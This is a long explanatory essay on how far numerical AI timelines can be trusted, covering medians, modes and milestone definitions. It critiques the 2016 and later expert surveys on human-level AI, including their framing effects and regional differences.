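# Precise dates for transformative AI: how far numerical AI timelines can be trusted, and how forecasters should state them

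## What does a numerical AI timeline say?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually one at which machines match or exceed people at nearly all work. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish these forecasts, and others use them to plan research, policy and careers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes three early examples in a short history of forecasting methods. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has held since 2001 that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

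Moravec and Kurzweil each gave a year. Legg gave a probability with his, which is more informative because it shows how sure he is. Many forecasters now give a probability for every year.

### The curve behind the date

A forecaster who does not know when a milestone will arrive can still estimate, for each future year, the probability that it will have arrived by then. These probabilities form a cumulative distribution, a curve that starts near zero and climbs. It never falls, because a milestone once reached stays reached. If T is the unknown arrival date, the curve's height at year t is the probability that T ≤ t. The usual summary numbers all come from this curve.

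Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 makes a good example. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI transforms the world within a few years. His milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the curve in an essay, Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, and his figures give these points on it:

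| Date | Probability that the milestone has arrived by then |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 27% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| some time after 2050 | 90% |

(The two January rows come from Ord's reckoning by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later.)

The median date is the year at which the curve crosses 50%, here 2030. Kokotajlo thought the milestone had an even chance of arriving by then. The mode is the single most likely year, when the curve climbs most steeply. It is easy to misread: even though 2028 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, he thought there was a 73% chance that 2028 would pass without the milestone.

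The 80% interval runs from the year the curve reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%. For Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, it ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, which left a 10% chance that the true date was earlier and a 10% chance that it was later.

The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades away, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and spread thinly over the later ones. Ord finds the same shape in the forecasts of people who disagree sharply about the date. His own forecast has it too, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included him, put the chance of the same milestone before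 2028 at 35–65%.

### What "AGI in 2030" could mean

People rarely describe the whole curve. They say "AGI in 2030" or "I have a four-year timeline", and the listener has to guess which point on the curve they mean.

Three forecasters could each truthfully mention 2030 in a talk, and the audience couldn't tell from the year alone whether it was an early, middle or late date in the speaker's forecast. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was 2030. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly come by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030", which puts 2030 close to the late end of his range. Ord, who quotes Amodei, gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a date around 2030 or 2031 is near his 20th percentile.

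*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, explains why the named year can't be read as the mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities. Most forecasters should allow some chance that the milestone never comes, for example because of an earlier catastrophe or an indefinite ban. The mean is then infinite if "never" is treated as infinitely late, however small the chance, and undefined if "never" is given no date at all.

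A conditional mean avoids this by averaging only over the cases in which the milestone does arrive. It is still fragile, because it depends heavily on the late tail of the curve, which forecasters know least about. If the latest 5% of those cases moved from 2060 to 2160, the conditional mean would move by five years and the median would not change. The median is also still defined when there is a chance of "never", provided that chance is below one half, which is a good reason for its popularity. Some forecasts do have late tails like this. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027 in September 2025, but forecasters still put 2.2% of the probability beyond the year 2200.

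A named year is most often a median, sometimes a mode, and sometimes no specific statistic. Confusing the first two has already led to misleading news reports. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and his co-authors began drafting *AI 2027*. By the time they published, it had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the mode, or most likely year. Around the end of 2025 the group released a new model with later dates, and the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), all four had compared the old mode with a new figure based on median settings, which exaggerated the change. They had also taken the new figure from the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to December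 2030. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not given its old medians much prominence.

Ord thinks the problem goes beyond journalists. He expects nearly everyone to hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", and most people to treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He has no survey to back this up, but the coverage of *AI 2027* fits his view. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027, which it never was.

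### Which event?

A date also needs an event, and here the vocabulary is loose. Four terms come up constantly:

- Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Authors set the threshold differently. Ord's examples include an AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.
- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's version is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
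- HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term in this sense comes from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the subject of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).
- FAOL, or full automation of labour, is the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a later survey in the same series, gives the instruction that went with it: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

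AGI is the most loosely defined of the four. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a longtime researcher on AI forecasts, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to dispute the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model then in use, already met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. But she did not think the word was worth arguing over, and proposed another milestone: a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and growing if all humans died. She thought this more likely than not within ten years. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* keeps the term but defines it more strictly, requiring AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped "AGI" in favour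 of a series of narrower milestones, starting with an AI that can take over all of a leading company's coding.

Even technical-sounding labels change meaning between surveys. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the researchers told most respondents that HLMI meant machines able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so the two sets of HLMI dates are forecasts of different things.

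The choice of event can shift a forecast by years. Metaculus runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one. To count as general, a system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to catch it out, according to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In October 2026 the median was September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one. People call both questions "the Metaculus AGI forecast", though their medians are about three years apart. The gap can be far larger at the late end of a forecast. A reader commenting on *Broad Timelines* pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually everything cognitive, ran from 2027 to 2195.

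Better definitions would not settle the whole dispute, because forecasters also disagree about the world. In a 2023 debate, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil all forecast when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Sometimes forecasts differ even where the definitions leave hardly any room for a gap. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which the 50% date for every occupation (FAOL) was 2116, about 70 years after the one for every task (HLMI).

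Precise definitions also have drawbacks. One commenter on Ord's essay objected that his thresholds were vague, differed from one another, and would become less useful as the world got close to them. Ord agreed that they were vague, but replied that he wants to know by when people must have solved the problem of controlling advanced AI, and no precise, checkable milestone marks that moment. A forecaster who switches to "99% of remote jobs" gets a clearer question, but must then forecast how that date relates to the one that matters. The forecaster must also consider the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with the power of AI. Ord's defence is fair for the essay, whose argument doesn't depend on the exact threshold, but the vagueness still makes it harder to check later whether his 2038 was right.

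Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues wrote that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Someone who expects governments to slow AI development could accept their whole analysis and still predict a later year.

### How fine is "fine-grained"?

A timeline is fine-grained when the forecaster uses it to distinguish neighbouring years, such as 2030 and 2031, or probabilities a few points apart, such as 27% and 30%. These two kinds of precision are equivalent because the curve converts years into probabilities. Kokotajlo's curve climbs 35 points between January 2029 and January 2033, a little under nine a year, but only 13 points over the next four years, about three a year. In that later period, a forecaster who distinguishes the start of 2034 from the start of 2035 claims to tell roughly 66%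 from 69%.

Published numbers are often at least this precise. Metaculus displays its medians to the day. In early December 2026, its median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, having moved nearly seven months earlier since October. In December 2025, Kokotajlo put a 9% chance on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on there still being no AGI in 2050. He wrote "say" before each figure in the AI Futures Project post, which suggests he did not mean the last digit very seriously.

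The accuracy of numbers like these is judged by a forecaster's track record, which shows whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time across many forecasts. Whether the evidence justifies so much precision is a separate question, since a forecaster may hit the right year by luck or have evidence that supports only "somewhere between 20% and 50%". Deciding whether to publish the number also requires considering how readers will act on it. People may mistake a careful median for a deadline, but even a rough guess can prompt a government to prepare in time. The newspapers' confusion over *AI 2027* is relevant to that decision, but not to whether Kokotajlo's probabilities were any good.

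## What did the 2016 survey find, and does it give a usable median date?

Two studies are called "the 2016 survey" from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published one in 2016, using answers they had collected in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and four colleagues collected answers for the other in May and June 2016 and reported them in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The research group AI Impacts ran that survey, and three of its five authors gave FHI as an affiliation in the preprint. The usual headline date is 2040 for Müller and Bostrom's poll and 2061 for the survey by Grace's team, so confusing the two can cause an error of two decades.

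### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied (31%).

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
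| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as one that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The researchers chose the term to avoid the associations of "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", and in hindsight thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean of the 50% dates was much later, 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past. These figures exclude the 4% of respondents who ticked "never" for the 50% date and the 16.5% who did so for the 90% date.

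The survey's weak point is its choice of respondents. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who ran his own survey in early 2017 partly in response, objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts. He also objected that the largest group came from conferences for people working on general intelligence, who might be expected to think it near. The table fits his suspicion, since that group supplied 42% of the replies and had the earliest median, ten years before that of the most-cited authors.

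People who thought the subject misguided may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to find out whether their views differed, but only three answered, too few to tell.

In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled a different group, the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Walsh, none of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later than that, and 25% said never. But superintelligence requires much more than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, so we can't conclude from this poll that 2040 was too early for HLMI.

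Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to get well-founded predictions. AI Impacts' list of such studies, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), miscopies one of their results, giving 2040 instead of 2050 for the most-cited authors.

### How the 2016 survey worked

Grace's team avoided a hand-picked sample by writing to everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. Of these 1,634 researchers, 352 (21%) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the future of AI, the team offered payment, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left the subject out of the invitation. Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, so the individual results come from fewer than 352 people.

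They also made the definition of HLMI stricter, requiring machines to beat people at every task rather than match them at most professions. Grace (2017) explains in *Some survey results!* that the team feared people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance.

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The team then fitted a curve to each person's points by least squares, using the gamma family, a set of smooth rising curves with two adjustable numbers. They averaged these curves, so the group's probability for 2050, for example, is the mean of everyone's probability for 2050. This average reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45 years. A subset of respondents forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation instead of every task. Their average reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years.

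A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points a respondent gave. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the same method on the 2023 survey's data and found some very poor fits. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve had it at 99.98%. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that match all three points exactly hardly changed the group's curve, so bad fits to some individuals are a poor reason to reject the 45-year estimate.

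The averaging matters more, because it explains why the group's 10% date, 2025, was earlier than the typical respondent's. People asked for the year with a 10% chance gave a median answer of 15 years, and people asked for the chance within 10 years gave a median answer of 1%. The mean reaches 10% sooner because a minority with very early dates raises it. For example, if one person in ten is sure that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other nine people rule it out, the mean is 10%, although nobody in the group holds that view. "10% by 2025" was therefore not the opinion of a typical researcher in 2016. Adamczewski found the same pattern in 2023, with the mean above the median in the early years and below it in the late ones.

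The published curve also has a 95% confidence band, which shows how much the average might have moved with a different draw of respondents, not the range of opinion. The individual curves spread much more widely, and the respondents did not seem to know it. According to Grace, more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

### Why people quote 2056, 2057 and 2061

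All three dates come from the same answers. The average curve reaches 50% in 2061, 45 years after 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the later surveys in the series, uses this date for the 2016 survey, as does the current version of the list by AI Impacts.

The other two do not use the curves. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI had a median answer of 40 years. Counting from 2016 gives 2056, the figure in the older version of AI Impacts' list. In a June 2017 post, Grace gives this median as both "40 years" and "2057", so she apparently counted from 2017.

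The 2057 figure also appears in the journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which uses it to check whether machine-learning researchers are typical of AI experts in general. The paper compares it with Walsh's medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, calls his question "almost identical" to its own, and concludes that its findings are robust to surveying other kinds of expert.

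That is too generous, because the closeness of Walsh's dates to 2057 may be a coincidence. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, under which a machine needs to match a typical human at most professions. This is an easier event, so if the two samples had agreed about the future, Walsh's should have given an earlier date, but it gave a slightly later one. His dates are also less exact than they look. His respondents chose from a short list of options that included 2050, 2075 and 2100, and he found the median by interpolating between the two nearest, so 2061 and 2065 both mean "somewhere between 2050 and 2075".

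### Asking for a year and asking for a chance

The most serious doubt about the median comes from a test that Grace's team built into the survey. Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing, in which the question names a probability and the respondent supplies the number of years. The other half got the fixed-years framing, in which the question names a number of years and the respondent supplies the probability. Both ask for points on the same curve. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw medians, before any curve fitting:

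| What machines could do | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| A truck driver's job | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| A surgeon's job | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| An AI researcher's job | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Every job (FAOL) | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (the last within 40 years) |

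(The paper's appendix gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40.)

The half of respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of automating surgeons' work 30 years away, while the half who supplied probabilities put it 50 years away. For truck drivers, whose jobs seemed easier to automate, both halves put the 50% chance 10 years away and differed only at higher probabilities.

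The HLMI row contains the same kind of contradiction. If half of a group expects at least an even chance of HLMI within 40 years and everyone else expects less, the group's median answer to "how likely is it within 40 years?" must be about 50%. The survey's median was 30%. Choosing a different curve can't remove this contradiction, because the argument doesn't rely on a curve.

A curve does help to show how large the gap is in years. Grace's team did not do the following calculation, which is only an illustration. A Weibull curve is a common choice for waiting times, and has the form

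F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where F(t) is the probability that the event has happened within t years, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The respondents who supplied probabilities gave medians of 10% at 20 years and 30% at 40 years. A Weibull curve passes through both points if k is about 1.76 and λ about 72 years. It then reaches 50% at λ × (ln 2)^(1/k), or roughly 58 years. That would be 2074, eighteen years later than the 2056 from the other half of the sample.

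The 58-year figure is approximate, because 50% lies beyond the last point respondents supplied. The curve also gives about 3% at 10 years, where the median answer was 1%. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits that early point a little better and puts the median near 65 years. Both curves put the median much later than 40 years.

The paper's own regression shows a gap of similar size. After controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations, respondents who supplied years had median dates about 29% nearer than those who supplied probabilities. The result is only just significant at the usual 5% level, but the effect appeared in all the prediction questions and in pilot studies. Grace reports that the team also saw it in most of the questions they had tested earlier on online workers, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers.

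Grace's team found no clear guidance in the forecasting research on which framing to trust, and gave the two equal weight. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but it makes the 45-year figure partly a product of the survey's design. The headline date would have been earlier if everyone had been asked the fixed-probabilities question, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and later if everyone had been asked the fixed-years question, even though the researchers' views about AI would have been the same.

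### Every task and every job

The difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates is larger still. Logically, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but the average curves put FAOL 77 years later. In the raw answers, the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the chance of FAOL was 0.01%. Respondents also expected an AI researcher's job to be automated in 50 years, ten years after machines could do every task, including those in AI research.

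*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers possible reasons for the gap without settling on one. Respondents may not have thought of jobs as bundles of tasks. Also, only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which could have made its dates earlier. But this condition is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since it would do so only if respondents expected disruption severe enough to delay AI by decades.

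The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when four particular jobs would be automated. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. The median date for a 50% chance of automating that job was 100 years away, close to the 90 years for all jobs. A person who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for the whole set, while one who reads the phrase "every task" may never think of a hard case. If so, the FAOL answers might be the more considered ones. They might also be too late, because the hardest job a person can think of is not necessarily typical of what delays automation. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because no group answered the HLMI question after the same questions about jobs.

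### Who answered

Forecasts also differed by region. The average curve for respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The two countries with the most respondents differed similarly, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The regional groups are small (68 people for Asia and 64 for North America), but the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. The gap was even wider for FAOL, at 104 years for the Asian group and 169 for the North American group. For particular jobs, the gap varied. The two groups nearly agreed on truck drivers, at 10.2 and 10.6 years, but the Asian group put retail salespeople 10 years away and the North American group 20.

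Undergraduate degrees are a rough stand-in for where people come from, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* does not explain the split. Whatever its cause, it makes the overall median depend on who publishes at two conferences. The median would have been 2046 if all the respondents had studied in Asia, and 2090 if they had all studied in North America. If the share of authors with Asian undergraduate degrees rises between one survey and the next, the median will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

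Seniority and citations, by contrast, did not predict people's dates. This weakens the case for improving the median by giving more weight to the most accomplished researchers. If experience in machine learning made people better at forecasting HLMI, one might expect veterans to differ from newcomers in a consistent direction. But the estimates are imprecise. An increase of one standard deviation in citations could go with dates about 30% nearer or 17% further away, so the survey rules out only large effects.

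The 79% who did not reply may have held different views, but these null results make that less of a worry. The team looked up public information on 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. They described the differences as small, but non-respondents averaged 11.1 years in the field and 4,528 citations, against 8.6 years and 2,741 citations for respondents. Neither difference is likely to be chance, so the survey under-represents senior and much-cited researchers. This probably had little effect on the median, since neither trait was clearly linked to the dates people gave. Region would have mattered much more, but the regional make-up of the two groups was about the same.

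The check can't detect a difference in opinion between people of the same age, region and standing. Leaving the subject out of the invitation reduced the risk of such a difference, and it's hard to see what else the team could have done.

### The case for asking AI researchers

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might be bad at predicting AI, an objection that appears in the paper itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did. AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs.

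They reply that progress over long periods has been surprisingly regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, even though nobody could foresee the individual breakthroughs. AI performance in game-playing and computer vision had shown similar trends, which experts could use to forecast. They also reply that the average of many people's predictions tends to be much better than that of one person picked at random.

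Regular progress means that someone could forecast AI by extending trends, not that the respondents did so. They had about 12 minutes for the entire survey, and a third of those asked said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that push most people the same way, as the framing effects do. Thousands more respondents would have made the 40-year and 30% figures more precise, but still inconsistent with each other.

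*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace and Salvatier also co-wrote, is more cautious than the original paper. It treats the framing effects as evidence that even the respondents' combined answers are not an accurate guide, and points out that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. It still ranks them among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because they know the technology. That seems right, but they could still be wrong by decades. The survey's forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, many of them due within ten years, offer a more direct test of these researchers' accuracy.

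### What the median can be used for

The survey gives a usable answer to some coarse questions, such as whether machine-learning researchers in 2016 regarded human-level AI as science fiction. The typical respondent did not. Both halves of the sample gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, although they disagreed about the 50% date. A funder who needed only a 10% chance within two decades to justify research on the consequences could have acted on that. This result holds only for the "every task" wording. Respondents who had been thinking about particular jobs gave almost no chance of full automation in the same period.

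The median can also serve as a baseline for changes of opinion, if the definition and framing stay the same. Grace noted that forecasts were later than in earlier surveys, whose medians for something like HLMI ranged from 2035 to 2050. She used the raw 40-year median for this comparison because respondents to the earlier surveys had also supplied years, while the 45-year figure includes answers to a question that wasn't in those surveys. Even her comparison can't separate how much of the delay came from a change of mind and how much from the harder definition. Comparisons with the later repeats need the same care. Their 50% dates were 2060 in 2019 (in *Forecasting AI Progress*), 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

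The 2016 median is too imprecise for a fine-grained timeline. The five-year gap between 2056 and 2061 comes from the choice of statistic. The date also shifts by about two decades with the framing of the question, by more than four decades with the respondents' region, and by more than seven decades when the question is about jobs instead of tasks. None of these differences is a reason to believe that HLMI will arrive earlier or later, so a forecaster who uses "2061" to favor the 2060s over the 2050s is relying on a difference the survey did not measure.

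Writers who cite these surveys seldom mention any of this. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. He recommends quoting at least two points on the curve instead of a single median year, and combining the task and job questions into one forecast. The first suggestion would improve reporting of any of these surveys. The second is more doubtful for 2016, because a blend of 45 and 122 years would hide that respondents gave incompatible answers. It would be more informative to quote each answer with its question. In 2016, machine-learning researchers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 40 years away when asked to name a year. When asked for a probability, they gave it only a 30% chance within 40 years. They put a 50% chance of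 machines doing every job about 90 years away.

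## Do later expert surveys give a steadier date?

Researchers have asked about human-level AI several more times since 2016, once with a sample eight times as large. For six years the headline date for HLMI hardly moved from the 2061 of the 2016 survey. Then it fell to 2047 in 2023. The surveys differed in both respondents and milestones:

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
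| Walsh, early 2017 | 200 AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| | 101 roboticists | Same | 2065 |
| | 548 readers of a news site | Same | 2039 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| | 49 people from the 2016 survey | Every task | 2076 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task (HLMI) | 2060 |
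| | | Every job (FAOL) | 2164 |
| The same paper, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
| | | Every job (FAOL) | 2116 |

(For 2022 and 2023 the table gives the size of the whole survey. Fewer people answered each question.)

### 2017 and 2019

Walsh surveyed AI experts and non-experts to see whether the experts were more cautious. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news, who answered an invitation at the end of an article about a poker-playing AI. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2060, while the experts' dates were 2035 and 2109. Walsh concluded that the public's expectations may need to be lowered. But people who choose to take a survey after reading about AI are a poor sample of the public, and we can't tell from the gap alone which group was right.

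His questionnaire also provides some evidence on why questions about jobs get later answers than questions about tasks. Before giving dates for HLMI, respondents judged whether automation threatened each of 70 occupations within two decades. Considering so many jobs may have made the experts more cautious, which would help explain why they gave a date as late as 2061 for a fairly easy milestone. But the readers went through the same list and still gave 2039, so the exercise can't have pushed everyone towards very late dates.

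For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences used in 2016. They received 524 replies, of which 296 contained usable forecasts. Their result of 2060 is close to the 2016 survey's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they changed both the definition of HLMI and the method of combining answers. They took the median of each of the two numbers that define a person's gamma curve, which is less sensitive to outliers than averaging everyone's probability for each year. The same method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers, so with the same method the date moved back by only two years.

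The change of definition is harder to correct for. Most respondents in 2019 were forecasting an easier event than the 2016 group was, so they should have given an earlier date if opinion had stayed the same. Researchers may have become more pessimistic, or they may have paid little attention to the exact definition. Either way, the agreement between 2058 and 2060 is weak evidence that opinion was stable.

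The 49 people from the 2016 survey offer a cleaner comparison, because they answered the original question again in the same framing. In a little over three years, their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. With so few people, chance could explain the change. The newly recruited researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 group had for some nearer milestones. For example, they expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059.

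### The drop in 2023

AI Impacts ran its next two surveys in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023 and published them together in 2025. Of the people it contacted, 17% took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2023 sample was nearly four times as large as the 2022 sample, mainly because the team added authors from four more conferences and journals.

Between the two surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Researchers do seem to have changed their minds. The added venues probably don't explain the shifts, since respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, because both shifts were statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and *Thousands of AI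 Authors on the Future of AI* describes an eventful year of broad progress.

The shifts of 13 and 48 years are nearly the same size in proportion. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and for FAOL from 142 years to 93, a cut of about 35% in both cases. Answers to the two questions differ by decades on the date but show almost the same proportional change, which is a good reason to trust these surveys more on changes than on dates.

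The shifts in the HLMI and FAOL dates agreed much less over the longer period from 2016 to 2022. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. (The original analysis gave 122 years, which suggests a date slightly later than the later paper's 2136.) The HLMI question alone would have made opinion look steady.

For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average 50% date moved just one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also included in 2016, 15 had later dates in the new surveys. So since 2016, researchers had brought forward the date when AI could do every task (HLMI), but pushed back the dates for most of the individual tasks. The two changes don't strictly contradict each other, because the hardest tasks determine when HLMI arrives and most of the listed ones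 are much easier. But it is hard to see what reasoning would produce both, and the earlier HLMI date may owe more to a general mood about AI than to a reassessment of what remains to be done.

### The old contradictions in a larger sample

Framing affected answers at least as much in the later surveys as in 2016. In 2019, respondents asked for years gave dates 57% nearer than those asked for probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

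The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and jobs also remained. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The researchers do not know the reason, and the explanations they consider apply equally to the 2016 survey. If both questions describe the same event, the whole gap comes from how the questions are framed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* includes a third estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. The estimate assumes that progress continues at the same rate, so a third of the distance covered in ten years implies twenty more years. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but only for single areas of AI, and reaching human level in all of them could take longer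 than in the typical one. The estimate also ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% thought it had been slower.

The larger sample narrowed the confidence band around the average curve, but we can't tell from it whether 17 or 34 years is the better answer.

The form of the answer matters even more when probabilities are small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Those who saw example odds of rare events gave estimates that were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the result is still a reason for caution about the early part of a timeline, where a survey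 may report a chance of 1% or 0.01% within ten years. A different answer format might have changed that figure greatly without much effect on the median.

Question wording also affects experienced forecasters' answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ended in October 2022, included superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI in terms of cheap AI fully replacing human labour, or something comparably profound, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The second definition is probably harder to meet, but a forecaster who wanted a single date from the superforecasters would have to choose between the two definitions.

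### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

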